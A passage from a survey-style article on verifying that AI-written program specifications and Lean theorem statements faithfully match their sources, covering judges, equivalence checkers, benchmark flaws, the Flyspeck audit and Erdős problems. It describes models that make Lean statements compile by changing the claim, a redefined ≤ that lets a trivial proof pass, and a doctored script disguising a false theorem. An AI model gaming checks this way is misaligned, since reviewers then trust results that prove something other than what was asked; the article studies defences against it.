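For the maximum of a = 1 and b = 2, the correct output is 2. The weak specification accepts 2, so it is sound on this test. If the wrong outputs are 0 and 1, it rejects both and scores 100% for completeness. If they are 1 and 3, it rejects only 1 and scores 50%. The measure's usefulness therefore depends on the choice of wrong outputs, and Lahiri notes that they should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

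The method found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that experts had missed when they labelled the same specifications. Specifications generated from descriptions can also be useful in ordinary software. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

### When the tests share the misunderstanding

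The main weakness of this approach is that the tests may come from the same misreading as the specification. In the earlier example of removing duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], suppose the user wants repeated numbers removed entirely, which gives [1, 3, 4], but a model assumes that one copy of each should stay. It writes a specification based on that assumption, along with tests that treat [1, 2, 3, 4] as correct and [1, 3, 4] as wrong. The specification accepts the first output and rejects the second, so it scores perfectly on both soundness and completeness even though it doesn't match what the user wanted.

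So the scores measure how well the specification agrees with the tests. They reveal mistakes in the notation, because a model that reads the task correctly and then writes "and" for "if … then" will probably contradict its own tests. They don't reveal a misreading that affects both the specification and the tests. VeriSpecGen has this problem to some extent because it gets the expected outputs by running a reference program, which either comes with the task or is written by a language model. Ye and colleagues avoid deriving the specification from that program's code, but if the program is based on a misreading of the task, the expected outputs will be wrong too.

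Lahiri accepts that only users can settle what they meant, and tries to ask them few, easy questions. His example is TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then shows the user a possible test and asks whether it is right. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder may ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, repeats don't count, and TiCoder discards the candidates that keep them.

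In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84% with a few questions, though the study was small and used benchmark problems. Errors can still occur. A user can misjudge an example, and if every candidate program is based on the same misreading of the task, the programs don't disagree and the user gets no question. Using candidates from different models should make a shared misreading less likely.

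### Specifications for people who don't read code

Asking about examples works when the result is a list or a number. Many people now have AI systems build whole web applications, and judge them by clicking around. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) lets these users state what they expect by selecting parts of the application. In one example, a shop displays "Discount applied!" when a customer enters a promotional code, but neither displays nor saves the reduced total. A user can specify that clicking the button to apply the code must change both the displayed and the saved total. FlowCheck translates this into a query over the program's code and reports the violation without running the application.

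Before designing the language, Vir and colleagues had three AI systems each build four applications and compared the results with expectations they had written down in advance. Writing the expectations first helps guard against shared misunderstanding, because they did not come from the generated code. The researchers found 23 distinct failures, of which the finished language can fully express 11. It can't express anything that requires running the application, such as whether an outside service returns the right value.

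They then inserted 30 violations into four applications. FlowCheck found all 30 with no false alarms, while the best language model found 26 when asked to look for bugs. The perfect score applies to faults that violate a stated constraint, and the specification language cannot fully express about half of the failures in the earlier study.

The constraints can also be too weak. One of the paper's examples is

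$$P\bigl(w(\text{cartCount}) \mid A(\text{addCharger})\bigr) = 1,$$

which means that whenever the user clicks the button to add a charger, the program must write a value to the cart's item count. The 1 stands for "on every path through the code". A program that resets the count to 0 on each click satisfies this constraint. The language allows a stronger version, which requires the new value to be the old one plus 1, but the user or the AI system writing the constraint has to realize that it is needed.

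## Using machines to compare a formal statement with its source

People can test a program specification by seeing which sample outputs it rejects. A theorem statement has no outputs to test, so someone has to compare it with its source. Language models now translate mathematics into Lean faster than people can read the results, so software does much of this comparison. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that developers also use such automatic checks to train translation systems. A system trained with a check that accepts unfaithful statements learns to produce them.

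### What the type checker establishes

Every Lean statement must first pass the type checker, the part of a proof assistant that checks that expressions are well formed. It rejects invented names and attempts to add a number to a set. It has no access to the source, and it accepted the misplaced parenthesis in Erdős problem 1054 because the resulting statement was still well formed.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had a system built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level statements. One was that a nonempty set of real n×n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The source implicitly assumes the matrices are invertible, but the translation doesn't require it. Since Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis, and the translated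 statement is false.

When a model can see Lean's error messages, it may fix the errors by changing the claim. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and 45 of those passed a fidelity check. With access to the error messages, it produced 203 that compiled, and 127 of those passed. The number that compiled but failed the fidelity check rose from 9 to 76.

Across 65 combinations of models and methods, Poiroux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.655 between the share of translations that type-check and the share that people judged correct. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) also found that type-checking measures fidelity less well than a method that probes a statement's consequences. Type-checking is still useful as a filter. Poiroux and colleagues had GPT-4o produce 50 translations of each exercise, discarded those that didn't type-check, and picked one of the rest by comparing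 them with each other. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 31.0% to 45.1%.

### Proving equivalence with a reference statement

If a trusted formal version already exists, software can try to prove that it and the new statement imply each other. When any proof is allowed, unrelated theorems can pass this test, because any two theorems are logically equivalent and a prover can establish each one without using the other. Li and colleagues give the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational".

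BEq, which Qi Liu and colleagues published in 2025, therefore restricts the prover. Write R for the reference, C for the candidate and $\mathcal{L}$ for the library. BEq accepts the pair if

$$\mathcal{L},\,R \;\vdash_{\text{restricted}}\; C \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{L},\,C \;\vdash_{\text{restricted}}\; R,$$

where each proof also has to mention the statement it assumes. BEq first tries a Lean command that searches for a lemma to finish the proof, then a language model limited to eleven proof commands. BEq+, by Poiroux and colleagues, replaces the model with fixed strategies. It tries to match the conclusions of the two statements and to derive the hypotheses of one from those of the other. If that fails, it uses the assumed statement's conclusion as an intermediate step.

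On 3,752 pairs that people had labelled, 98.0% of the pairs BEq+ accepted were correct, but it accepted only 48.3% of the correct ones. For example, it might miss the pair "Q(n) holds for every natural number n ≥ 1" and "Q(m + 1) holds for every natural number m", which make the same claim. To derive the first from the second, a prover has to choose m = n − 1 and show that m + 1 equals n, and a fixed list of strategies may not include that step. Li and colleagues found that many of the pairs their own search missed required building a new object to plug into the other statement. Giving the search 8.9 times as much computing time added at most three pairs out of 407.

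These misses hardly affect rankings. Across the 65 combinations, BEq+ scores correlated at 0.974 with human judgment. But the misses lower the absolute figures, with BEq+ accepting 23.4% of GPT-4o's filtered translations when people judged 45.1% correct.

False acceptances usually happen when a proof command finishes the proof using only the library, so the proof doesn't need the assumed statement even if the statement's name appears in it. Li and colleagues assembled 100 non-equivalent pairs to provoke such errors, including ten that BEq+ was known to accept. BEq+ accepted 54, including all 18 in which one statement was the other plus an extra true claim. The set was built to be difficult, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are in practice.

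Their alternative is to let any prover write the proof and then audit it. The audit allows only certain steps, such as rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation from the library or changing variables. When GPT 5.6 Sol could use any valid argument, it proved that each statement implied the other for 43 to 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs, depending on the prompt. The audit rejected all of these proofs. When the prompt asked for faithful derivations, the audit accepted proofs for 330 of 407 equivalent pairs.

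The perfect score on the 104 pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the audit helped choose the pairs. All of them were originally labelled "equivalent", and 88 came up for relabelling partly because the audit had failed to certify them in both directions, though a person made every final decision. The evidence is better for the paper's simpler search, which uses no language model. It accepted none of the 832 pairs originally labelled non-equivalent, while BEq+ accepted 8.

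### Translating back into English

Without a reference formalization, the formal statement has to be compared with the ordinary-language source. In back-translation, one language model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the source, since it might otherwise read the intended meaning into the Lean text. A second model then compares the translation with the source. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses models from two different families and has the second model decide whether the translation and the source imply each other.

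Literal back-translations can make a correct statement look wrong. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses the identity

$$\Gamma(s)\,\Gamma(1-s) = \frac{\pi}{\sin(\pi s)}$$

as an example, where Γ extends the factorial to complex numbers. Textbooks exclude whole numbers s, for which the right side would divide by zero. In Lean the identity holds there too, because Mathlib's conventions make both sides 0. An accurate back-translation would begin "for every complex number s", and a strict judge could reject it for leaving out the exclusion. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes back-translation as a guarantee that a statement keeps its meaning. That is too strong, although the method also includes a numerical check and a check for vacuity.

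*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared a back-translation judge with Lean experts on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition-style problems in English and Lean. The table shows the share of test problems counted as correctly translated for two translation systems, Herald and Kimina.

| Translator | Attempts per problem | Automatic judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
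| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt, the judge was too strict and must have rejected at least a third of the Kimina translations that the experts accepted. With 128 attempts, it was too lenient, often because it dismissed small differences that changed the meaning. Some of this reversal probably comes from the scoring method. The automatic score apparently counts a problem as translated if the judge accepts any attempt, while the experts looked only at the first attempt that compiled. A judge that wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations has a 98% chance of accepting at least one of 128 bad translations, if its errors are independent.

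### Scoring translation and proof together

Developers had usually tested translators and provers on miniF2F separately, and the best published results were 97% for translation and 69% for proof. If success at one were independent of success at the other, a combined system would solve about 67% of the problems. Ospanov and colleagues scored the combination as an Olympiad would. The system started from the English problem and got credit only if the theorem it proved matched the original. The best result was about 36% according to their paper's abstract and 34.8% according to its introduction.

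Part of the drop came from translators that were less accurate than their automatic scores suggested. The rest came largely from the benchmark. In more than half of its problems, the English and the Lean differed in some way, and the paper classes 169 of the Lean versions as simplified or excessively simplified. Some gave away the answer, and others covered only non-negative numbers when the problem was about all real numbers. The prover Goedel-V2 had proved 42 of the 45 most simplified test problems. With the difficulty restored, it proved 36, and an older prover fell from 21 to 10.

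Another 16 statements, 13 in the test set and 3 in the validation set, were unprovable because of mistakes such as missing brackets or the wrong library function. After repairs, Goedel-V2 proved 8 of the 13 and 1 of the 3. According to *Formal Conjectures*, provers now routinely solve over 99% of miniF2F. Provers can't have reached that score on the original test set, because its 13 unprovable statements limit any score to about 95%.

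The paper provides two corrected versions. On the easier version's test problems, the best combined score was 69.7%. The abstract reports a best accuracy of 70%, up from 40% on the original, but the results list 49.2% for the same translator and prover on the original test problems, so the correction added about 20 points.

### Asking a language model directly

Zhang and colleagues have GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each compare the source with the Lean statement, without back-translation, and grade the fidelity from 0 to 10. A translation passes if it compiles and both grades are at least 9.

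To test this rule, three reviewers who didn't know the grades assessed 59 translations by the prover Aristotle. The rule agreed with the majority of reviewers in 54 cases (91.5%). Pairs of reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of cases, so the rule did about as well as another reviewer would. LeanScorer, an earlier method that also uses a language model, agreed with the majority in 45 cases.

The majority confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections. One wrongly rejected translation, about contractible spaces (those that can be shrunk continuously to a point), used Mathlib's own definitions. Every reviewer who scored it accepted it, but Gemini gave it 5. A disputed acceptance concerned the map that sends x to (x, 1). The translation states only that the map is injective, but the type Mathlib gives the map guarantees that it preserves multiplication. Both models gave the translation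 10. Two reviewers rejected it and one accepted it, because they disagreed about whether a property contained in the type counts as stated. Using two models does catch some errors, such as the faulty matrix statement, which Gemini gave 10 and GPT-5.2 gave 6.

A rejection means less as translators improve. Let e be the share of a system's compiling translations that are unfaithful, m the share of those that the judge misses, and f the share of faithful ones that it wrongly rejects. The share of rejections that point to a real error is then

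$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

If m and f are both 10%, this is 79% for a translator with 30% unfaithful output, and 8% for one with 1%.

GPT-5.2's grades for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, fit this pattern. It accepted 83% of the statements for each and rejected 54 compiling translations in all. Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those 54 and classified only 4 as translation errors. This review process had missed about one in six errors on cases labelled by people, and Opus was partly reviewing its own work. However, GPT-5.2 also gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent, so some of the inconsistency doesn't depend on any reviewer's opinion.

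Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, take a similar view of models trained to score translations. Such a score may reduce reviewing, but it doesn't establish that the formal statement is equivalent to its source.

### Trying to prove and disprove the statement

A prover can reveal that a formal statement is false or suspiciously easy without seeing the source. The *Formal Conjectures* project repeatedly runs provers on both new submissions and statements already in the collection. When a prover produces a result for an open conjecture, a person inspects it. If the statement is faithful, the project marks the problem as solved. Otherwise, someone corrects the statement for the next version of the benchmark.

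These inspections mainly reveal misformalizations, since a quick proof is usually more likely to come from a mistake in the statement than from the sudden solution of a problem that experts couldn't solve. A false alarm is a real solution that looks suspicious at first, and the only wasted effort is the inspection. The collection has also been used to confirm announced results. Formal proofs of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and of a solution to the Hopf problem, about the six-dimensional sphere, matched statements that people had written before the announcements.

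The project doesn't report how often this method agrees with experts, but its audit of 100 statements gives some idea of what the method misses. Seven statements had only shifted in meaning, and a proof of one of those wouldn't look suspicious. Another four were unprovable, yet AlphaProof didn't disprove any statement in its evaluation runs. AlphaProof also screens submissions, so the flaws it finds easily may already have been removed.

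### Can the translator and the judge share a misreading?

A language model that misreads a source may translate it wrongly and then approve the translation, and a different model may make the same mistake. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The researchers don't count this agreement as independent confirmation, because two 2025 papers, by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, found that different language models make correlated errors.

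Their own data allow a more direct test, because GPT-5.2 was both the translator and one of the judges. An expert reviewed 70 of its translations that both judges had accepted and confirmed 67, or 95.7%. The confirmed share for Aristotle's translations was also 95.7%. If GPT-5.2 often approved its own misreadings, its share should be lower than Aristotle's. If the expert's result holds for all 131 accepted translations, about six errors went undetected, compared with 54 confirmed errors among the rejections. The judges therefore missed roughly one unfaithful translation in ten.

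This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited. The samples are small, only one expert reviewed the 70 translations, and the statements come from four public textbooks, where unusual readings are probably rare. Claude Sonnet 5, from a third model family, disagreed with 11 of the 131 acceptances, although it may have been wrong about some. Nobody has measured shared misreadings on research problems, where the wording is more likely to be incomplete.

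People misread statements too. Lean showed that a majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, two of which the language models had rejected. One translation had dropped the condition a ≤ b, which made the statement false.

Comparison with the source also can't detect an error in the source. The later wording of Erdős problem 918 omitted the words "at most", so a translator and a judge could both have read it correctly and still approved the wrong problem. AlphaProof's trivial solution exposed the mistake because the prover worked only from the formal statement.

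## Reviewing statements and definitions in large mathematical formalizations

The theorem at the end of a large formalization may fit on one line and still depend on definitions spread over many files, so comparing that line with its source does not check the definitions.

Once the kernel has accepted the proof, people don't need to read most of the text, because the proof of any false intermediate lemma would have failed. Someone still has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, down to the notions built into the proof assistant. If one of these definitions is faulty, the kernel still accepts it, and the proof establishes a different theorem from the intended one.

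Reviewers can usually safely skip definitions that occur only inside the proof. A strange one can make the proof longer or impossible, but it doesn't change what the theorem means.

### The statement of the Kepler conjecture

According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a computer-assisted proof in 1998, but the exhausted referees never fully endorsed it. Hales then started Flyspeck, a project that completed a formal proof in 2014, mostly in the proof assistant HOL Light. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, puts its size at about half a million lines of proof script and its cost at 20 work years. The statement takes six lines. In ordinary notation, it is

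$$\text{for every packing } V \text{ there is a } c \text{ such that for all } r \ge 1:\quad |V \cap B(0,r)| \;\le\; \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2.$$

V is the set of centres of the small balls, which all have radius 1, and B(0, r) is a large ball around the origin. A small ball has volume 4π/3 and the large ball has volume 4πr³/3, so dividing the number of centres in B(0, r) by r³ gives the fraction of the large ball that the small balls fill, apart from effects at the edge. That fraction is at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as r grows.

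A reader has to check that "there is a c" comes before "for all r". If c could depend on r, the statement would be trivial, because a ball of radius r contains only finitely many centres and some c is always large enough. The condition r ≥ 1 is also necessary, because if one of the small balls is centred at the origin, the count is at least 1 for every positive r, while the right-hand side tends to 0 as r does.

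Hales deliberately kept volume and measure out of the statement, so readers do not have to check how the library defines them. He notes that using a cube as the container would have removed π as well.

A reviewer can find what else needs checking by looking up the definitions of the names in the statement, then the names in those definitions, and so on until only the system's primitives remain. A program can follow this chain too. Flyspeck proved its numerical inequalities in about 600 separate sessions of HOL Light and combined the results in a modified version of the system. This version accepted a theorem from another session only if the theorem's entire history of definitions, types and axioms was identical in both sessions.

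*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) includes a theorem for human readers that collects familiar facts about the notions in the statement of the conjecture. The table shows the main facts.

| Notion | Fact in the theorem |
|---|---|
| packing | two centres less than 2 apart are the same point |
| number of elements | the empty set has 0 and {a} has 1; for a union, add the sizes and subtract the overlap |
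| square root | for x ≥ 0, √x is at least 0 and its square is x |
| π | π/4 is within 1/(2n+3) of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … ± 1/(2n+1), for every n |
| distance | the usual formula in three coordinates |
| origin | the point (0, 0, 0) |

Only one number satisfies the condition on π for every n, since the permitted error shrinks to 0. A reader who accepts this doesn't need to know how the library constructs π. The entry on the number of elements is important because HOL Light's counting function also returns some unspecified number for an infinite set. That is harmless here, since a ball can contain only finitely many centres that are at least 2 apart. The theorem leaves out the definition of the ball B(0, r), so a reader has to look that up.

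All this fits on about a page. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams counts around 450,000 lines of script for the main text of the proof, which expand into about 1.3 billion elementary inference steps.

### A definition that fails at zero

The faulty definition of polynomial growth in *Formal Conjectures*, described earlier, is a good example of the errors reviewers have to find in such a reading. Let growth(n) be the number of group elements you can reach in at most n steps, where each step multiplies by an element of a finite generating set or the inverse of one. The definition required growth(n) ≤ C·nᵈ for every n, including 0, which forces d to be 0 and leaves only finite groups.

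This would distort any theorem that uses the definition. In 1981 Mikhail Gromov proved that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth exactly when it is virtually nilpotent, a condition that all finite groups and all finitely generated commutative groups meet. Under the faulty definition, it is trivial to prove that polynomial growth implies virtual nilpotency, because only finite groups satisfy the definition. The converse is false, because the integers are virtually nilpotent but fail the definition. A prover could return a short, valid proof of what looks like the hard direction of Gromov's theorem.

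One test lemma would have exposed the mistake:

`theorem integers_grow : HasPolynomialGrowth (Multiplicative ℤ)`

Lean uses `Multiplicative ℤ` for the integers under addition when a definition expects multiplicative notation. With S = {1}, the growth is 2n + 1, which is at most 3n for n ≥ 1. This proves the lemma with C = 3 and d = 1 for the corrected definition, which starts at n = 1. With the original definition, the proof fails at n = 0, where it would need 1 ≤ 0.

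A definition also needs to be tested on an example it should exclude. In the free group on two generators, words in which no generator is next to its own inverse all give different elements, so up to n steps reach 2·3ⁿ − 1 elements. That eventually exceeds every bound of the form C·nᵈ. If the definition let C depend on n, this group would pass along with the integers. This is the same mistake as letting c depend on r in the Kepler statement.

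### Test lemmas, worked examples and reviewers

Of the 2,144 test statements in *Formal Conjectures*, 2,103 have a proof in the repository. Another 608 statements develop the basic theory of new definitions, and these two groups of supporting statements make up 36.4% of the collection. Supporting statements account for 1,455 of the 1,800 statements taken from the OEIS but only 654 of the 3,424 about Erdős problems. This is probably because the OEIS lists the first terms of each sequence, which gives formalizers ready-made values to test.

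Before the first public release in May 2025, experts including core Mathlib maintainers audited the general set-up and the initial problems. The acknowledgements name six of these auditors. The collection has since grown a lot, so its 291 corrections don't show how many mistakes the auditors missed.

One of the six, Johan Commelin, had led the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In December 2020 Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he wanted more certainty about an argument that few people had checked in detail. Commelin's group finished the proof in Lean in July 2022. The final statement is about one line long, but it mentions objects such as Ext groups of condensed abelian groups, which require many layers of definitions.

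The project's repository therefore has a folder of worked examples about the notions in the statement. Sometimes a few properties determine an object completely. For instance, the real numbers are the only complete ordered field up to isomorphism, so a proof that Lean's real numbers form one shows that they are the right object, however they were constructed. For other notions, examples only make an error less likely, but they let a mathematician who knows the subject and not the code judge whether the definitions behave as they should.

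Mathlib depends on public review. A maintainer must approve every change before it enters the library, and reviewers often ask for a more general version. Heavy use also helps expose errors, since a wrong definition of a common notion would make standard theorems about it unprovable. Neither check prevents someone from picking a correct definition of the wrong notion, as happened with partitions of a group in Erdős problem 274.

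*Formal Conjectures* keeps 251 files of additional definitions and lemmas outside Mathlib, partly so that new conjectures don't have to wait for Mathlib's review and next monthly release. A reader with limited time should check project-specific definitions like these first, because fewer people have used them.

### What Flyspeck's audit left open

Adams argues that independent experts should audit large formalizations and should assume bad intent, since contributors may have money or reputation at stake. Reading the proof scripts is a poor way to do this. To show why, he changed an exponent in a theorem from 2 to 4 in a real Flyspeck script, which made the theorem false, and added a few words of code that disguise an arbitrary claim as a theorem. He printed part of the altered script, which HOL Light had accepted. Over 30 other places in the scripts use the same command name innocently.

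In his procedure, the auditor reruns the project, records the elementary inference steps, replays them in a separate system that he trusts, and inspects the contents of that system. The doctored script would fail when the auditor tried to record it. Rerunning the main text of Flyspeck took about 3.5 hours, and recording it took 7. The replay took about 6 hours in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant built for checking, and just over 30 minutes in a stripped-down HOL Light. Both displayed the expected theorem, and HOL Zero listed no added axioms.

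Adams then reviewed the statement and the definition of a packing. He left the remaining definitions, including those of distance, balls and the number of elements in a set, for a full audit. He had worked on Flyspeck, so he doesn't count his audit as independent.

The theorem he replayed states that the Kepler conjecture follows from three computed results. One is a complete classification of the "tame" graphs that could encode a counterexample. The team proved this classification in another proof assistant, Isabelle, then translated its statement and the definitions it uses into HOL Light by hand. Hales and colleagues consider this translation their greatest vulnerability to error, although it involves no mathematical reasoning.

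Someone therefore has to review a definition that would normally stay inside the proof. If the HOL Light version of "tame" covered graphs that the Isabelle version excludes, the proof would rely on a classification that nobody has proved. A narrower HOL Light version would be safe, because the Isabelle proof would then cover more graphs than necessary. At least three groups have rerun every part of Flyspeck, but that doesn't show that the HOL Light and Isabelle definitions are compatible. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison produced another translation of the classification, and according to Hales someone still has to check that it is compatible with his.

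### When the display misleads the reader

A reviewer usually reads a statement as the software displays it, and the display can be misleading. Adams shows how to make HOL Light print this theorem:

`|- ?x. !y. y = x`

The theorem is only that some x equals a variable v, but the name of v is the text "!y. y". Since `?` and `!` stand for "there is" and "for all", the theorem appears to mean that some x equals every y, which is false for whole numbers.

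Ordinary notation can mislead too. HOL Light doesn't display types, so "x = y for all x and y" may appear without any sign that x and y range over a type with a single element, where the claim is true. Lean's usual display also omits most types, so a reader who sees 1 / 2 can't tell from those symbols whether the value is one half or 0.

Wiedijk calls a system Pollack-inconsistent if it can display proved theorems as text that leads to a contradiction when read back in. The name refers to Robert Pollack, who wrote in 1998 about how to believe a machine-checked proof. Adams notes similar problems in Isabelle, Coq (now Rocq) and Mizar, an older proof assistant. Such problems can also arise by accident, for example when an automatic proof routine generates a variable name that clashes with a constant.

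Displaying every type and bracket removes the ambiguity but makes statements very hard to read. In Adams's example, "if x < y then x ≤ y" grows from one line to six. HOL Zero instead uses ordinary notation designed to be unambiguous, and its developers offer $100 for each flaw in its logic or its display. When Adams wrote in 2016, the most recent flaw dated from 2011.

### Checking that a proof proves the agreed statement

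When somebody else, or a machine, supplies the proof, the reviewer also has to know that it proves the statement they reviewed. The same text can mean something else in another file. These two lines are valid Lean:

`local instance : LE ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩`

`theorem all_le (a b : ℕ) : a ≤ b := trivial`

The first line redefines ≤ on natural numbers so that it always holds. The kernel then correctly accepts a proof that every number is ≤ every other. A person who compares only the theorem's wording with the agreed version will see no difference.

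Comparator, from the organization that develops Lean, and SafeVerify, by an independent developer, are designed to catch this. Comparator starts from two files. The challenge file contains the definitions and the theorem, with a placeholder called `sorry` instead of a proof, and the solution file contains the theorem with its proof. The check has four steps:

1. Build each file in a sandbox, so that code in the solution can't tamper with the challenge.
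2. Compare the theorem's statement in the two files, along with every definition it uses. In the example above, ≤ refers to different definitions, so the solution fails.
3. List the axioms that the proof uses and reject any that the user hasn't permitted.
4. Replay the solution in the kernel, and optionally in a second, independently written one.

SafeVerify makes a similar comparison between two compiled files and rechecks what they contain, but not the libraries they import.

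With these tools, the reviewer needs to read only the challenge file and whatever it imports. A challenge file that imports only Mathlib may contain just one new definition and one theorem. The reviewer still has to trust the kernel, the sandbox and the copy of Mathlib on the machine. A faulty definition in the challenge passes every step, because the solution contains the same fault.

Lean proofs normally use at most three axioms: equivalent propositions are equal, one can choose an element from any nonempty type, and related elements become equal when a type is divided into classes. The project behind *Formal Conjectures* permits only these. An unfinished proof adds another, because the placeholder `sorry` counts as an axiom. The project also rejects proofs that run compiled code and add an axiom that the result is right, because accepting them would mean trusting the compiler as well.

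An axiom list does not show a theorem's hypotheses. Flyspeck's main theorem had a clean list even though it assumed the graph classification.

Tools that require identical statements also affect how people write open problems. The earlier format of *Formal Conjectures* put the unknown answer inside the theorem, so a solver had to edit the statement to solve it. The answer now has its own definition, so a solver can fill it in without changing the theorem.

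### Statements written before the proof

If the people who prove a theorem also write its formal statement, they may adjust the definitions when the proof gets stuck, perhaps without noticing that the meaning has changed. They can't do this with a statement that others published earlier. A challenge file written after the proof gives reviewers something short to read, but it doesn't rule out such adjustments. An early statement can still contain honest mistakes, and an audit found 14 among 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures*.

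Several results announced in 2026 were for problems that already had formal statements. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which is that a map given by polynomials, such as (x, y) ↦ (x + y², y), has an inverse also given by polynomials if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. Levent Alpöge found a counterexample with the language model Claude Fable, and a formal proof in the *Formal Conjectures* repository confirmed it against the existing statement. This case is easy to review because the statement needs little beyond polynomials and a determinant, and a counterexample can be checked by calculation.

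The Hopf problem is whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning complex coordinates near every point with complex-differentiable changes between them. Alpöge announced that it does. Boris Alexeev's formal proof, in a separate repository, also used the existing statement.

The definitions need more attention here. Suppose a formalization asked for a complex structure on the sphere's points without requiring it to fit the sphere's usual topology. The problem would be trivial, because one could copy the structure of three-dimensional complex space to the sphere through any one-to-one matching of their points. A reviewer therefore has to find the part of the statement that rules this out.

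OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations concerns a Clay Mathematics Institute problem. Under the official description, by Charles Fefferman, a proof of any one of four statements solves it.

| Alternative | Setting | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all of three-dimensional space | none | every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution for all time |
| B | flows that repeat periodically in space | none | the same |
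| C | all of three-dimensional space | allowed | some smooth starting flow and smooth force have no such solution |
| D | flows that repeat periodically in space | allowed | the same |

OpenAI claims C and D. Since its result is about fluids under an outside force, it leaves A and B open.

C and D state that no solution exists for some starting flow and force, so the definition of a solution is a critical part of the formal statement. If that definition included a condition that no flow can meet, both would be trivially true. The limits on the starting flow and the force are just as important, because without them it might be easy to choose a force for which no solution exists.

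According to *Formal Conjectures*, the technical changes OpenAI made to the collection's statement are in its imports, attributes, namespace and notation. People who maintain the original statement made this comparison. Changing the notation is harmless if the new symbols stand for the same definitions, which Comparator can check.

The evidence for the proof itself is weaker. *Formal Conjectures* describes the Jacobian and Hopf results as confirmed, but for Navier–Stokes it reports only OpenAI's announcement and the matching statement, not an independent replay or an expert review of the argument. A replay and a review would be separate checks, and Jiang and colleagues distinguish rebuilding a formal proof from independently reconstructing its mathematical argument. The Clay Institute's prize rules also require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

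## Judging solutions that meet the wording but miss the purpose

A literal solution meets the wording of a task but not its intended meaning. A proof that passes every check against its statement can still be a literal solution, so someone has to decide whether it answers the question people cared about. Mathematicians now have many of them to judge because AI systems attempt long lists of open problems. The catalogue of Paul Erdős's questions provides the best evidence of how common literal solutions are.

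### Seven hundred open problems

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems the catalogue listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and has a component that checks them. Of its answers, 212 passed this check. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant area, narrowed these to 27, which specialists examined closely. The table shows the final verdicts.

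| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not mean to ask | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |
| Unclear, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |

Of the 200 answers with a clear verdict, 63 were correct under some reading, but 50 of those 63 (about four in five) missed the intended question. An answer's correctness alone was therefore poor evidence that it settled Erdős's problem.

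Misread problems are overrepresented among the successes, because most of the 700 problems were too hard for Aletheia under the intended reading, and a misreading often made a problem easy. So that ratio does not mean that four fifths of the catalogue's statements are faulty. It should improve as solvers get better at the intended problems.

Only some of the 50 cases were due to faulty wording, where the website or Erdős himself had left something out or copied it wrongly. More often, Aletheia took a technical term in a different but valid sense, because nobody had given it the conventions on the catalogue's website. One such term was "convolution". For a set of numbers, an additive convolution counts the ways to write n as a sum of two members, while a Dirichlet convolution counts the ways to write it as a product of two members. For the set of all positive whole numbers and n = 6, the first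 gives 5 and the second gives 4.

The longest and hardest part of the work came after the proofs had passed, when the team had to find out whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Nine of the 13 good answers were already in the literature. Feng and colleagues write that formal verification cannot help with these difficulties. The kernel cannot, but a formal statement specifies which convolution an answer uses, so a reviewer can find that kind of misreading without going through the proof.

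### A correct answer to a flawed question

The paper's appendix describes a harder case, Erdős problem 75. Like problem 918, it is about colouring infinite graphs, here those with chromatic number ℵ₁. A set of points is independent if no edge joins any two of them. The catalogue's question was whether there is such a graph in which, for every ε > 0, every large enough finite subgraph has an independent set of more than $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ points, where n is the number of points in the subgraph.

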